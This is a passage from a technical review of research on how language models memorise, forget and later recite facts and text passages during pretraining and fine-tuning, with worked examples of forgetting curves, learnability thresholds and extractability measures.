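| Compositional | constant | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

With OLMo's own learning rate, the model forgets more slowly at the last checkpoint. With a constant rate, this advantage disappears for memorisation and semantic probes, and the memorised sentences fade faster at the last checkpoint. The slower forgetting late in training therefore seems to come from smaller updates rather than a more mature model, although compositional probes still fade a little more slowly at the last checkpoint. The constant-rate runs also used batches a sixteenth as large to save computing time, so the two sets of figures are not fully comparable.

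In most cases, the model forgot paraphrased passages more slowly than duplicated ones. On memorisation probes, the decay constants for paraphrased passages were 0.20, 0.21 and 0.18 from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. Duplicates produced a larger gain at first, even on reworded probes, but by step 2,000 the two conditions were at about the same level. Chang and colleagues suggest this is one reason removing duplicates from training data improves models.

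### The learnability threshold

A new exposure to a fact adds to whatever gain remains from the last one. If that gain has already run out, the model starts again from nothing, and training for longer with the same interval between exposures doesn't help. Chang and colleagues use the term "learnability threshold" for the longest interval at which gains can still build up. They propose it as an explanation for why models do badly on facts that few texts mention.

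With a threshold of 105 billion tokens, a fact would have to appear about 14 times, evenly spaced, in a training run of 1.5 trillion tokens. The threshold is very uncertain. For the seven-billion-parameter model, estimates for different checkpoints, probes and conditions range from 72 billion tokens to over a trillion, because a slight change in the slope of the line greatly shifts the point where it reaches zero. Chang and colleagues also point out that the real threshold probably differs between facts, depending for example on how many related facts the training text contains.

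Even if a fact appears more often than the threshold requires, the right answer may not become the most probable one. Suppose each exposure produces a jump of 0.5 nats, and each jump fades independently along the line in the worked example. If the fact appears every 5,000 steps, the total just before each new exposure levels off at about a third of one jump, which makes the right answer only 1.2 times as probable as it was at the start. If the fact appears every 500 steps, the total levels off at about five jumps, which makes the answer 13 times as probable. A probability that started at 0.001 would still be only 0.013, and some wrong answer will usually be more probable.

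This is why one exposure rarely leads to recall. It also suggests a different reading of "patterns first, facts later". In these experiments, the model starts learning a fact at the first exposure, but its answers change only if enough small gains build up. A test that counts correct answers would detect the learning only once the right answer became more probable than every alternative.

*Train Once, Answer All* roughly indicates how much repetition a model needs to learn facts in a full training run. The experiment added texts about invented entities, in the style of Chang and colleagues, while training a version of OLMo 2 from scratch on 210 billion tokens. Every 1,000 steps, a program checked how probable the facts were under the model and adjusted how often they appeared afterwards. The texts took up 26 million tokens in all. At the end, the knowledge probe averaged 0.05, below the target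 of 0.08, and the model correctly answered 25 per cent of the questions about the facts.

Batch size also affects the threshold. Reducing the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128 lowered the estimated threshold at the middle checkpoint from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion, a factor of 37. Chang and colleagues conclude that large batches help models retain facts. However, the threshold fell only by a factor of 2.3 when measured in training steps, so most of the difference arises because a small-batch model makes 16 times as many updates on the same amount of text.

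Repetition can improve recall at first and then make it worse. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports on models that were trained further on documents about real entities. How often an entity had appeared in pretraining was the best predictor of whether a model learned updated facts about it, and several rare entities were never learned by any model. But even for common entities, performance improved for a few passes through the documents and then declined. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained for 100 passes, recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, while the model's predictions of the documents kept improving before levelling off.

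### Comparing a model with its twin

Chang and colleagues compare a model with its own earlier state, but the rest of the training text also changes the model's probabilities. A cleaner method is to train a second model without the passage, which measures counterfactual memorisation. Speck and Shepard did this in *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), using eight random seeds and GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the 256 sequences in the batch with one containing a 194-token passage. Until then, runs with the same seed were bit-for-bit identical.

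The passage had two versions, one about Jimmie Nicol, whose name appears four times in the training text, and one about the invented Gizmo Harrington. Fifty steps after training on one version, models predicted it better than models trained on the other, by 0.044 nats per token for Nicol and 0.039 for Harrington. This held for every seed. By the end of training, the difference was no longer detectable. The experiment would probably have detected a difference as large as the earlier one for the Harrington passage. For the Nicol passage, it could reliably detect only differences of 0.079 nats or more, so the null result is only weak evidence that the effect had faded.

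By step 200 of this experiment, the models had read about 52 million tokens and, judging by the similar models of Chang, Tu and Bergen, were probably still in or near the n-gram phase. Even so, a single passage had a measurable effect on them. This shows that text-specific learning can begin very early, but not that models can recall facts that early.

The replaced sequence also had a lasting effect on the parameters that depended little on its content. At the end of training, the distance between a model trained on one of the passages and its twin was 44 per cent of the distance between two models with different seeds. Random keyboard characters changed the parameters about as much as either passage did. A large change in the parameters is therefore poor evidence that a model still retains an example.

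Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, made a similar comparison with a larger model and thousands of real documents. They repeated the last stage of training of OLMo 2 1B, which covers 50 billion tokens in 23,852 updates, and used the officially released model as the twin. They paired documents of similar length, source and difficulty, and inserted one from each pair at random. For 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, a single exposure improved the log probability by an average of 0.0221 nats per token at the end of training, equivalent to making each token about 2 per cent more probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85 per cent of pairs.

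The model's predictions improved by 0.042 nats per token on the scientific partner papers, which it had never read, because it had trained on other inserted papers. Reading a particular paper improved predictions on it by only a further 0.023 nats per token. Without the partners, most of the improvement on a paper could have been mistaken for memory of that paper.

The intermediate checkpoints show that the model forgets some of what it reads, even though documents read early and late had gained about the same amount at the end of training.

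| When the model read the document | Gain at the next checkpoint (nats per token) | Share left at the end | Gain left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.084 | 21% | about 0.018 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.022 | 82% | about 0.018 |

The learning rate falls steadily to zero during this stage, so early documents produce a larger jump, but that jump has more time to fade. The two effects happen to cancel here, but they would not with a different learning-rate schedule.

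These data also allow a rough test of the forgetting curve beyond the 1,500 steps that Chang and colleagues observed. For all the documents together, 68 per cent of the gain remained after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39 per cent after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19 per cent after 12,000 to 16,000. These are shares of the gain at the first checkpoint after the exposure, which came an average of 495 updates later. The line from the worked example, measured from the same checkpoint, gives 72, 41 and 15 per cent. The close match is partly luck, since the models, batch sizes and learning rates differ. Measured in tokens instead of updates, the line gives 76, 50 and 28 per cent.

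Banaei and colleagues also found that the gain grows almost exactly in proportion to the number of exposures, from 0.023 nats per token after one to 0.16 after eight and 0.73 after 32. Even 32 exposures therefore only about double the average token's probability. The average token is often already easy to predict, so a fact's object may gain much more. But raising an object's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 takes 3.9 nats.

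### The effect of later text

Forgetting also depends on what the model is trained on afterwards. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) studied this in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. They taught Qwen3-4B invented facts one at a time, using either the same statement in two fixed formats or 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences. After 20 facts, the model correctly answered 1 per cent of questions about the earlier facts if every fact was taught with repeated statements, and 46 per cent if every fact was taught with varied examples.

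This could mean that varied examples make a fact more durable, or that they do less damage to older facts. To separate these explanations, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten others, choosing the teaching method independently for the first fact and the later ones. The table shows how many questions about the first fact the model still answered correctly.

| How the model learned the first fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts through varied examples |
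|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Teaching the later facts through varied examples raised retention of the first fact by an average of 37.6 percentage points (95 per cent interval 28.9 to 46.3). How the model had learned the first fact made no clear difference. Varied examples may help partly because they change the parameters less than the same number of training steps on a single repeated sentence. O'Neill and colleagues did not control for update size.

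The model could retain traces of a fact even when it answered questions about it wrongly. O'Neill and colleagues looked at 54 cases in which the model had learned a fact from repeated statements and later failed every question about it. In the median case, the fact's statement kept 69 per cent of the log probability it had gained. Just over two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later. This resembles the temporary loss of access to old biographies that Palit and colleagues found, although O'Neill and colleagues did not show that the lost facts could be recovered. Even with varied examples, the training also lowered the model's average score on unrelated questions from 81 to 62 per cent.

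These results don't carry over directly to pretraining. In fine-tuning, the model trains on one fact for 24 consecutive steps and then moves straight to the next, with no ordinary text in between. In pretraining, a fact shares its batch with millions of other tokens, and the text that follows is already varied. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, the later text was the same for duplicated and paraphrased passages, so it can't explain the difference in how fast the model forgot them.

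Wang and colleagues developed a mathematical theory of why continued pretraining on new facts erases facts learned earlier. Their one-layer network stores a table of how strongly each token supports each possible answer. The entries for a token change only when that token appears, and each appearance moves them towards the values that would best predict the current training text. So if later text never mentions the name "Marta", the entries for that name stay the same, but if it mentions other Martas, their facts gradually replace the old ones.

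The theory implies that what the model eventually remembers depends on the new text and not on what it knew before. One common remedy is to penalise changes to important parameters by adding a term to the loss:

loss = loss on the new text + (k/2) × Σ ωᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the old value of parameter i, ωᵢ its estimated importance, and k the strength of the penalty. Wang and colleagues argue that the penalty slows forgetting but hardly changes the final result, because many of the parameters that help store a fact have low importance scores and so get little protection. In their tests with the small Pythia model, it delayed the loss of old biographies but did not prevent it.

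Mixing in some of the old text works better because it changes the values the table moves towards. Suppose "Marta" was followed equally often by Paris and London in the old text, and is always followed by Rome in the new text. With new text alone, the network ends up giving Rome a probability of 1. If a tenth of the training text is old, it ends up giving Rome 0.9 and Paris and London 0.05 each, so the old associations survive weakly. Covering many facts also helps. Replaying one biography of every person preserved more than replaying two biographies of half the people.

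In this theory, the difference from the final values shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each appearance of a token, which would make forgetting exponential. Chang and colleagues measured much slower forgetting. Both could be right if a fact depends on many associations that fade at different speeds, since the slowest would preserve some of the gain long after the others had faded.

### Predicting what a model will memorise from one pass

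The average gain from one exposure is small, but a model can reproduce some texts after seeing them once. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) tried to identify these texts in advance. Their study concerns fine-tuning and verbatim memorisation, not pretraining or fact recall. They fine-tuned models for one pass on a million sequences and counted a sequence as memorised if the model reproduced its second 50 tokens when given the first 50. They excluded sequences that the model could already complete before fine-tuning. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters memorised between 0.015 per cent of sequences in ordinary web text and 4.6 per cent in company emails.

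One of their main predictors is similar to effectivity. Before fine-tuning, they take a single gradient step on one sequence x, measure how much its loss L falls, and then undo the step:

drop(x) = L(θ; x) − L( θ − η∇L(θ; x); x ) ≈ η × ‖∇L(θ; x)‖²

Here θ is the parameters and η is the learning rate. The approximation on the right holds for small steps, and under it the drop is large when the sequence has a large gradient. Effectivity, by contrast, measures the effect of a passage that shares its batch with thousands of other sequences.

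Borkar and colleagues combined this drop with other measures, such as the sequence's initial loss and how well the text compresses. For the Pythia model, a randomly chosen memorised sequence scored higher on the combined measure than a randomly chosen unmemorised one 90 to 99.9 per cent of the time, depending on the type of text. In code, mathematics, web text and books, 39 to 78 per cent of memorised sequences had a faster drop than at least three quarters of sequences with similar initial losses. A further 1 to 27 per cent already had a very low loss before fine-tuning.

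The speed of learning depended partly on pretraining. Borkar and colleagues counted how often the 8-grams in each sequence's second half occurred in Pythia's training text. In code, the median count was about 97,500 for sequences with a low initial loss, 637 for those whose loss fell quickly and 114 for those whose loss fell slowly. Among sequences that were equally easy to learn, the model mostly memorised those whose 8-grams were also common elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. For mathematical text whose loss fell quickly, the median count was about 4,700 for memorised sequences and 35 for the rest. Many sequences that a model memorises in one pass are therefore made up of n-grams it has trained on many times.

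## When facts and passages are memorised in full training runs

Experiments with planted texts show how an exposure affects a model, but the researcher chooses what the model reads and when. In ordinary training text, a fact appears at irregular intervals and in many wordings, so even finding its exposures is hard. A search for "Buffalo Bills" misses sentences that call this American football team "the Bills" or "the team", and a search for "Buffalo" also finds the city. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) dealt with much of this problem by labelling the people, places and other entities mentioned in English Wikipedia, then training models on the same text.

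### Real facts in a model trained on Wikipedia

Some of the labels are links that Wikipedia's editors had already made from names to articles. One program added labels by matching further names to entities, and another by identifying what phrases such as "the team" referred to. Together the labels cover 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities. Because each mention belongs to a chunk of text and each chunk to a known training step, the researchers can list every step at which a model was trained on a chunk that mentioned both the Buffalo Bills and their quarterback, Josh Allen. They count this co-occurrence as an exposure to the fact, although a chunk can mention both without saying how they are related.

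The largest models have one billion parameters. Each batch holds only about 33,000 tokens, so one pass through the 3.6 billion tokens takes about 110,000 steps. To test fact recall, Gottesman and colleagues used PopQA, a collection of questions about 11,000 entities, many of them obscure. They turned questions from it into unfinished sentences such as "Funny or Die Presents airs on the TV network". The models completed 7.4 per cent of these correctly overall, but 66 per cent of those whose subject and answer often co-occur. Co-occurrence predicted accuracy better than counts of either entity alone or views of their Wikipedia pages. Larger models did better on facts found in at least 100 chunks, but hardly any better on rarer ones.

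Gottesman and colleagues then tested a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps. They counted a fact as known if the model correctly answered at least one question linking its subject to its object. For each interval, they took the facts that had appeared during it and compared the model's answers at the start and end. A fact was "learned" if the model knew it only at the end, and "forgotten" if the model knew it only at the start.

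The model learned some facts in the first 20,000 steps and kept learning and forgetting facts throughout training. It learned the largest share in the last interval. The peak came between steps 80,000 and 100,000 for questions about countries, and between steps 60,000 and 80,000 for questions about religion. A plateau like the one in the experiments with invented biographies could have started and ended before the first test.

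The peak came late even though the learning rate was then at its lowest and each exposure moved the parameters least. But models also forget more slowly at low learning rates, so small gains are more likely to add up. In addition, a fact counts as learned only when the right answer becomes more probable than every wrong one. Suppose that twenty exposures have raised the right answer's probability from 0.05 to 0.25, while a wrong answer stands at 0.26. If the next exposure adds 0.02, the fact is counted as learned at that exposure, which contributed less than a tenth of the total gain. The analysis also has no comparison group of facts that did not appear in the interval, so some of the late learning may come from general improvement in the model.

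The model was more likely to learn frequent facts, and also more likely to forget them. Across all intervals, it learned 8 per cent of the facts that appeared in one to ten chunks, and forgot 5.2 per cent of those that appeared in more than a thousand. Lack of exposure can hardly explain why a model forgets a fact that has just appeared a thousand times. The way texts refer to the entities may matter, although the evidence is only correlational. Among very frequent facts, those the model got right had more training steps that named both entities explicitly, while texts about the others relied more on phrases such as "the 47th president" or "he".

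Another experiment suggests that many of the forgotten facts were barely known. Gottesman and colleagues counted how often the model's answer to a question switched between right and wrong over six checkpoints of a longer run. They then gave the final model a false statement followed by the question, as in "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". The more often an answer had switched during training, the more likely the final model was to repeat the false one. When an answer switches often, the right object probably scores only slightly higher than the alternatives, so a small change in the parameters is enough to turn "learned" into "forgotten".

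### Early work on verbatim memorisation

Research on word-for-word memorisation over training began with a much looser test. In 2022, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, counted a token of training text as memorised if the model gave it the highest probability of any token in the vocabulary:

M = (training tokens that the model ranks first) / (all training tokens tested)

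Tirumala and colleagues trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, mostly with many passes over a Wikipedia collection of 103 million tokens. Larger models needed fewer passes to get 90 per cent of the tokens right. The models memorised nouns, names and numbers sooner than verbs and adjectives, which is some evidence against the idea that models learn specifics last. The researchers suspected that names and numbers help a model to tell one training text from another, and found that a model memorised faster when they put a unique number in front of every text.

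To study forgetting, they took a partly trained model, trained it once on a set of new text, and then returned to the usual data. The share of tokens in the new text that the model predicted correctly fell quickly and then levelled off at a value they called the forgetting baseline, which was higher in larger models. The baseline is difficult to interpret because part of it must be ordinary prediction. Models also predict many tokens correctly in text they have never read, and larger models predict more of them.

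Getting single tokens right is also far easier than reproducing a passage. If a model had the same independent chance of getting each token right, the chance of 32 correct tokens in a row would be that number to the power of 32:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of 32 in a row |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3.4% |
| 98% | 52% |

A small improvement per token can thus look like a sudden leap in memorisation. Real passages don't follow this rule exactly. Biderman and colleagues expected something like it when they counted how many of the 32 tokens Pythia got right, but they found a large spike at 32 out of 32, so Pythia evidently memorises some passages as wholes.

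An engineer who wants to keep a model from memorising certain texts would like a warning before training ends, so Biderman and colleagues mainly tested how well the passages that are 32-extractable at an early checkpoint predict those extractable at the end. They used only passages from the first 23 million training sequences, so that the model had trained on all of them by the first checkpoint tested. The results for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia are below, with the paper's sequence counts converted into steps.

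| Step | Passages extractable at this step that are also extractable at the end | Passages extractable at the end that are already extractable at this step |
|---|---|---|
| about 22,500 | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| about 43,000 | 91.5% | 57.5% |
| about 63,500 | 91.3% | 64.1% |
| about 83,000 | 91.1% | 71.1% |
| about 102,500 | 91.6% | 80.9% |
| about 123,000 | 94.3% | 91.6% |

A passage that the model can recite early in training will very probably still be extractable at the end, but half of the passages that the final model recites were not extractable at step 22,500. (An earlier draft of the paper gave much higher figures in the last column because of an error in the analysis code.) The model had already read all of these passages by then, so something later in training must have made them extractable, perhaps further copies of the same text or a general improvement in prediction. Smaller models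 are no better a guide to what a larger model will memorise. The 12-billion-parameter model could recite 95.6 per cent of the passages that the smallest Pythia had memorised, but these made up only a fifth of its own total. *Position*, which uses memorisation as one of its main examples of what a science of training should be able to predict, still lists predicting which passages a model will memorise as an open problem in 2026.

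### High at the start, low in the middle, high at the end

Leybzon and Kervadec (2024), in *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, tested many more checkpoints, 112 in all, of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo model. They took the first 64 tokens of about 1.2 million documents from its training data and checked whether each checkpoint could produce the second half of each passage when given the first half. The final model could do so for 26,423 passages, or 2.19 per cent.

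Half of these passages first became extractable within the first 6 per cent of training. Among the passages that the final model could recite, the number already extractable rose by an average of 666 per checkpoint in the first fifth of training, by an average of 87 over most of the rest, and by 4,177 at the last checkpoint. Leybzon and Kervadec therefore describe memorisation as high early on and at the very end, and low in between, and they tentatively advise developers to put sensitive text in the middle.

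The jump at the end is largely a result of how Leybzon and Kervadec selected the passages. If a model can recite each of 100 passages at a random half of all checkpoints, about 50 will be extractable at the last checkpoint. If a researcher keeps only those 50, about 25 of them will be extractable at any earlier checkpoint, so the count appears to double at the end although nothing about the model has changed. Leybzon and Kervadec noticed this. When they selected passages using a checkpoint three quarters of the way through training, the spike moved there, and the count dropped straight afterwards.

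Comparing totals is fairer. The model could recite 24,687 passages three-quarters of the way through training and 26,423 at the end, a rise of about 60 per checkpoint. The early rise is real, but most of the late rise disappears when totals are compared.

The model also gained and lost many passages between checkpoints. Of the 4,722 that became extractable at the three-quarter checkpoint, all but 129 had been extractable earlier. The model lost 4,538 at the next checkpoint, but all except 102 of these later became extractable again. Leybzon and Kervadec found this puzzling because few of the passages seemed to have copies from which the model could relearn them. In one case, the model alternated between the correct continuation of a marketing text and a quite different one.

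A near-tie between two tokens could explain much of this. Each token a model generates becomes part of the context for the next. If the right first token has a probability of 0.49 and a wrong one has 0.51, the model writes the wrong one and may continue with an entirely different sentence. A tiny change in the parameters can then restore the whole passage. A continuation that looks forgotten may therefore be almost intact, and counting how many characters differ will not reveal this.

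Most of the passages that OLMo could recite early in training were probably stock text that also appeared in other documents. After the first 5,000 steps, less than 1 per cent of training, the model could already recite 3,096 of the sampled passages, and all but 6 per cent of these were still extractable at the end. Leybzon and Kervadec conclude that early memories "crystallise", but they had no record of the order of OLMo's training data. If the documents were well shuffled, the model had been trained on only about 11,000 of the 1.2 million sampled documents by then. To have learned the 3,096 passages from those documents alone, it would have had to memorise more than a quarter of them, compared with about 2 per cent by the end of training. Stock text would stay extractable because it recurs throughout the training data.

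They also repeated the analysis on a Pythia model and found similar but weaker trends. They took this as evidence that the learning rate does not explain the pattern, because they believed Pythia's learning rate was constant. But it also falls during training, so the result does not rule out that explanation.

### Four groups of passages in Pythia

Eichin and colleagues studied far fewer passages in much more detail, starting from the first steps of training. Their main model is the one-billion-parameter Pythia trained on the deduplicated data. They drew 32 passages for each of four groups, defined by whether the final model can reproduce the passage and how often its last 32 tokens occur in the training data.

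| | Up to five occurrences | More than five occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 32-extractable at the end | recollected | recited |
| Not 32-extractable at the end | control | duplicated control |

They left out code, passages with repeated parts and passages with many digits or capital letters, so most of what remained was ordinary English.

The average loss on recited passages diverged from the loss on control passages by step 256, and the loss on recollected passages did so by step 1,000, both within the first 1 per cent of training. By step 10,000, the model ranked the right token first for more than 80 per cent of the tokens in memorised passages. Full recitation came later, and nearly half of the memorised passages were 32-extractable by about the middle of training.

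Eichin and colleagues compare this with BLiMP, a test of whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a minimally different ungrammatical one. Pythia's score first levels off at around step 10,000. They conclude that memorisation happens while the model is learning basic grammar, or even before, rather than afterwards as "patterns first, facts later" would suggest.

### What one update does to a passage

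To explain the different curves, Eichin and colleagues break down the change in a passage's loss at a training step into contributions from each training sequence in the batch. Each contribution is a product of three factors:

change in loss on x due to z = −‖Φ(x)‖ × ‖u(z)‖ × cos( Φ(x), u(z) )

Here x is the passage of interest and z is the training sequence. Φ(x) is the gradient of the loss on x, averaged over the path the parameters take during the step. Its length is the sensitivity, which measures how strongly the loss on x responds to changes in the parameters. The vector u(z) is the part of the update that comes from z, and its length is the update size. The cosine is the alignment. It is positive if the update from z lowers the loss on x, negative if the update raises that loss, and zero if the update does not change it, however large the update is.

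The same formula gives a passage's effect on itself when z equals x. This self-alignment is less than 1 because Pythia's optimiser rescales each parameter's gradient separately, which turns the update away from the passage's own gradient. It was about 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages over most of training, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for both control groups. An exposure therefore has a larger effect on a memorised passage than on a control with the same sensitivity and update size.

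For recited passages, alignment with the rest of the batch was positive until step 128, turned negative at step 256 and kept falling. For recollected passages and controls, it stayed near zero. Weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step, also worked against memorisation of the recited passages. The damage was concentrated in the lower layers, where the loss on memorised passages was most sensitive to change.

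Some invented numbers show why a common passage might then need repetition. The sensitivity is 10 for both a recited and a recollected passage. One exposure to the recited passage makes an update of size 0.002 with an alignment of 0.35, which lowers the loss by 10 × 0.002 × 0.35 = 0.007. The rest of each batch makes an update of size 0.05 with an alignment of −0.002, which raises the loss by 0.001. Seven steps without another copy therefore cancel the reduction. One exposure to the recollected passage, with a self-alignment of 0.25, lowers the loss by only 0.005, but if its alignment with other text is zero, the rest of each batch does not reverse that reduction.

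Other text may disturb common passages more because it shares more contexts with them. A software licence consists largely of ordinary phrases that continue differently elsewhere. Training on text in which "the terms of" is followed by something else tends to make the model less likely to produce the licence's wording. A rare passage with unusual names shares fewer contexts with other text, so fewer updates affect the associations it depends on. This would agree with the theory of Wang and colleagues, in which the stored entries for a token change only when that token appears. Eichin and colleagues show the difference in alignment but don't test this explanation.

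It also doesn't follow that rare passages in general need no repetition. The recollected group contains only rare passages that the final model can recite, so it excludes any that other text had overwritten. Near-zero alignment may therefore be why these few survived, while most rare passages never become extractable. The controls can't be used to test this explanation, because in their case the model had memorised nothing that other text could overwrite.

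The figures for alignment also come from simulated exposures. Eichin and colleagues took a checkpoint, added the passages to a batch of other training text, and calculated the update that this batch would have caused. They had to estimate part of the optimiser's state and left out its running average of past gradients. The result describes how the model would have responded to a passage at that checkpoint. They did not look up when the model had read each passage, so it may not have been anywhere near that step.

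### Is the early separation memory?

The paper's claim that memorisation is under way by step 256 or 1,000 depends on what the model had been trained on by then. One pass through the deduplicated data takes roughly 95,000 steps. If the copies of a passage are scattered at random, the chance that the model has been trained on at least one of them by a given step can be calculated from the number of copies.

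| Copies in the data | Read by step 256 | Read by step 1,000 | Read by step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 1% | 11% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 5% | 43% |
| 100 | 24% | 65% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 93% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Recollected passages have at most five copies in the training data. The model should have read no more than one or two of the 32 in the sample by step 1,000, yet their average loss was already lower than the controls'. Memory of those exact passages can't explain this difference. Even by step 10,000, the model had probably not read most of them.

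Some of the early separation of recited passages could well be real memory. The group has no upper limit on how many copies a passage can have, and a licence with thousands of copies would have appeared several times by step 256. However, a text repeated this often is also close to being a long n-gram pattern.

The most likely explanation for the rare passages is that they were easier to predict from the start. Eichin and colleagues chose passages that the final model could recite, and a model is more likely to recite a passage made up of common phrases. Such a passage also has a low loss early on, when the model has learned little more than short n-grams. The model could also have learned most of the wording from near-copies with a changed name or date, which a count of exact copies would miss.

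Two other results in the paper support this. At step 10,000, the model correctly predicted 80 per cent of the tokens in memorised passages, almost double the share for the controls, so it would have got perhaps half of the memorised tokens right in ordinary text of this kind. Eichin and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell memorised passages from controls, using the loss and the three factors at a single checkpoint. At the earliest steps it was already right 67 to 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and it must have relied mostly on the type of text.

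By step 10,000, the same classifier reached 90.6 per cent with all the measures and 84.4 per cent with the loss alone. This forecast is useful even if it relies largely on the text being easy, because an engineer who wants a warning doesn't need to know why a passage will become extractable. However, the sample had only 128 passages, and half of them were memorised, whereas memorised passages are rare in real training data.

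Another problem is that the controls came from the end of the training order, so the model had not trained on them before the last checkpoints of its first pass, while the memorised passages could come from anywhere in the order. The gap in the middle of training therefore partly reflects the difference between text the model had read and text it hadn't. This doesn't affect the first 1,000 steps, when the model had read hardly any of the rare passages in either group.

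A causal test gives stronger evidence that the final model has stored something. Eichin and colleagues ranked parameters by how much each had helped lower the loss on the memorised passages through simulated exposures to those same passages. When they chose parameters using only information up to step 2,000, setting one in 5,000 to zero almost eliminated recitation in the final model, so the parameters that matter for recitation can be identified very early in training. With information from later in training, setting one in 50,000 to zero was enough, and the loss on the controls rose by less than 0.1.

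It is less clear that these parameters hold the individual passages. In the one-billion-parameter model, disabling a single attention head in the first layer left only a handful of the 64 memorised passages extractable. A head like this may perform a general operation on the context that any long recitation needs. *Position* describes related work in which over half of the interventions that produced memorised tokens relied only on general language-modelling components.

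### Studies that control for easy text

To distinguish memorised text from text that is simply easy to predict, we need to compare it with similar text that the model has not trained on. The fine-tuning study by Borkar and colleagues partly does this by comparing sequences with similar initial losses, a control that would be worth adding to the Pythia comparison. The study also found that easily predicted sequences overlapped with the pretraining data, which supports the suspicion about stock phrases.

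Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, estimated counterfactual memorisation in the released Pythia models without retraining them. Their method, known as difference-in-differences, comes from economics. They compare how much the model improves on a group of training sequences with how much it improves on text held out of training over the same period:

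memorisation = (change on trained text) − (change on held-out text)

Suppose the log probability of a group of sequences rises by 0.10 nats per token between the checkpoints before and after the model is trained on them, while the log probability of held-out text rises by 0.07. The estimated effect of training on the sequences is 0.03 nats per token. A difference in difficulty between the two groups doesn't bias this estimate, because it was already present at the first checkpoint. The method only assumes that the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate.

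Lesci and colleagues applied this to about 14,300 training sequences whose positions in the training order they knew to within 1,000 steps. The immediate effect of an exposure was larger earlier in training and followed the learning rate. Much of the effect then faded, and the remainder levelled off after about 25,000 steps. At the end of the first pass, they could no longer detect any effect for many of the earlier groups, and the effect was strongest for the most recent ones. The smallest Pythia model retained nothing measurable, while larger models retained more.

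This reverses the original Pythia paper's finding that a passage's position in the training order made no difference to whether the model memorised it. According to *Position*, the researchers had hypothesised that later text would be memorised more, and better methods eventually confirmed this. Lesci and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different measures and statistics. They also point out that a short or simple passage can be extractable because it is easy to predict, rather than because the model memorised it.

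Random insertion avoids such assumptions. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with one and eight billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. They randomly assigned book passages, biographies and test questions to appear between 0 and 256 times. Because the assignment was random, the texts with zero copies show how well a model does on equally easy text it hasn't read. For the same number of copies, models trained on the larger corpus memorised less.

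Wei and colleagues also trained six models with the inserted texts placed in different phases of training. Texts that appeared only early could be forgotten by the end, so Wei and colleagues recommend putting sensitive text early. Lesci and colleagues give the same advice, but Leybzon and Kervadec suggest putting it in the middle. Early placement has better support because the studies recommending it tracked when each text appeared in training. Passages that are extractable early do tend to stay extractable, but this is weak evidence about whether a model will retain an unusual text that appears only early.

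### Several dates for the same passage

These studies reach different dates partly because they measure different things.

| Study | What the model has to get right | Comparison | Are the exposure times known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottesman and colleagues | The answer to a reworded question | The same facts 20,000 steps earlier | Yes, as co-occurrences |
| Tirumala and colleagues | The next token | None for easy text | Yes |
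| Biderman and colleagues | 32 tokens in a row | The final model | All before the first test |
| Leybzon and Kervadec | 32 tokens in a row | Other checkpoints | No |
| Eichin and colleagues | The loss, single tokens and 32 in a row | Passages the final model can't recite | No, simulated |
| Lesci and colleagues | No threshold, only a higher log probability | Held-out text | To within 1,000 steps |

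A hypothetical example shows how all the findings can be true. Suppose a parish newsletter describes the founding of a church in stock phrases, apart from the founder's name and the year, and Pythia trains on it once, at step 50,000. By step 1,000, the model's loss on the passage is already below average because of the stock phrases. By step 10,000, it predicts 26 of the last 32 tokens correctly, though it still hasn't trained on the passage.

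Training on the newsletter at step 50,000 raises the probability the model gives to the name and the year, but only a comparison with held-out text can show that the newsletter caused the gain. At the next checkpoint, the model may get all 32 tokens right. It then gets one wrong, and the passage moves in and out of the extractable set until the learning rate is low enough that updates no longer change the result. If someone asks in different words when the church was founded, the model may give the right year only near the end of training, after other texts have mentioned it, or never.

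The points in training at which facts are memorised are also hard to compare between models. The Wikipedia models of Gottesman and colleagues are trained on 3.6 billion tokens over about 110,000 steps, whereas Pythia processes that many tokens in about 1,700 steps. Their "last interval" would therefore count as very early in Pythia's training if measured in tokens, but late if measured in updates or by the learning rate. Neither scale is obviously the right one, since forgetting seems to depend more on the number of updates, while the number of different facts in the training data seen so far depends on tokens.

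Studies disagree about when a model takes in new text most readily. Lesci and colleagues find the largest immediate effects early in training, when the learning rate is high. *Position* cites evidence that models take in the most 10 to 20 per cent of the way through, even though they have more unused capacity before that. It suggests that a model very early in training may lack the internal structure needed to store a passage word for word. In Pythia, that 10 to 20 per cent period would run from about step 14,000 to step 29,000, long after the loss on the memorised passages had separated from the loss on the controls.

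## How influence is calculated, and why the training stage changes it

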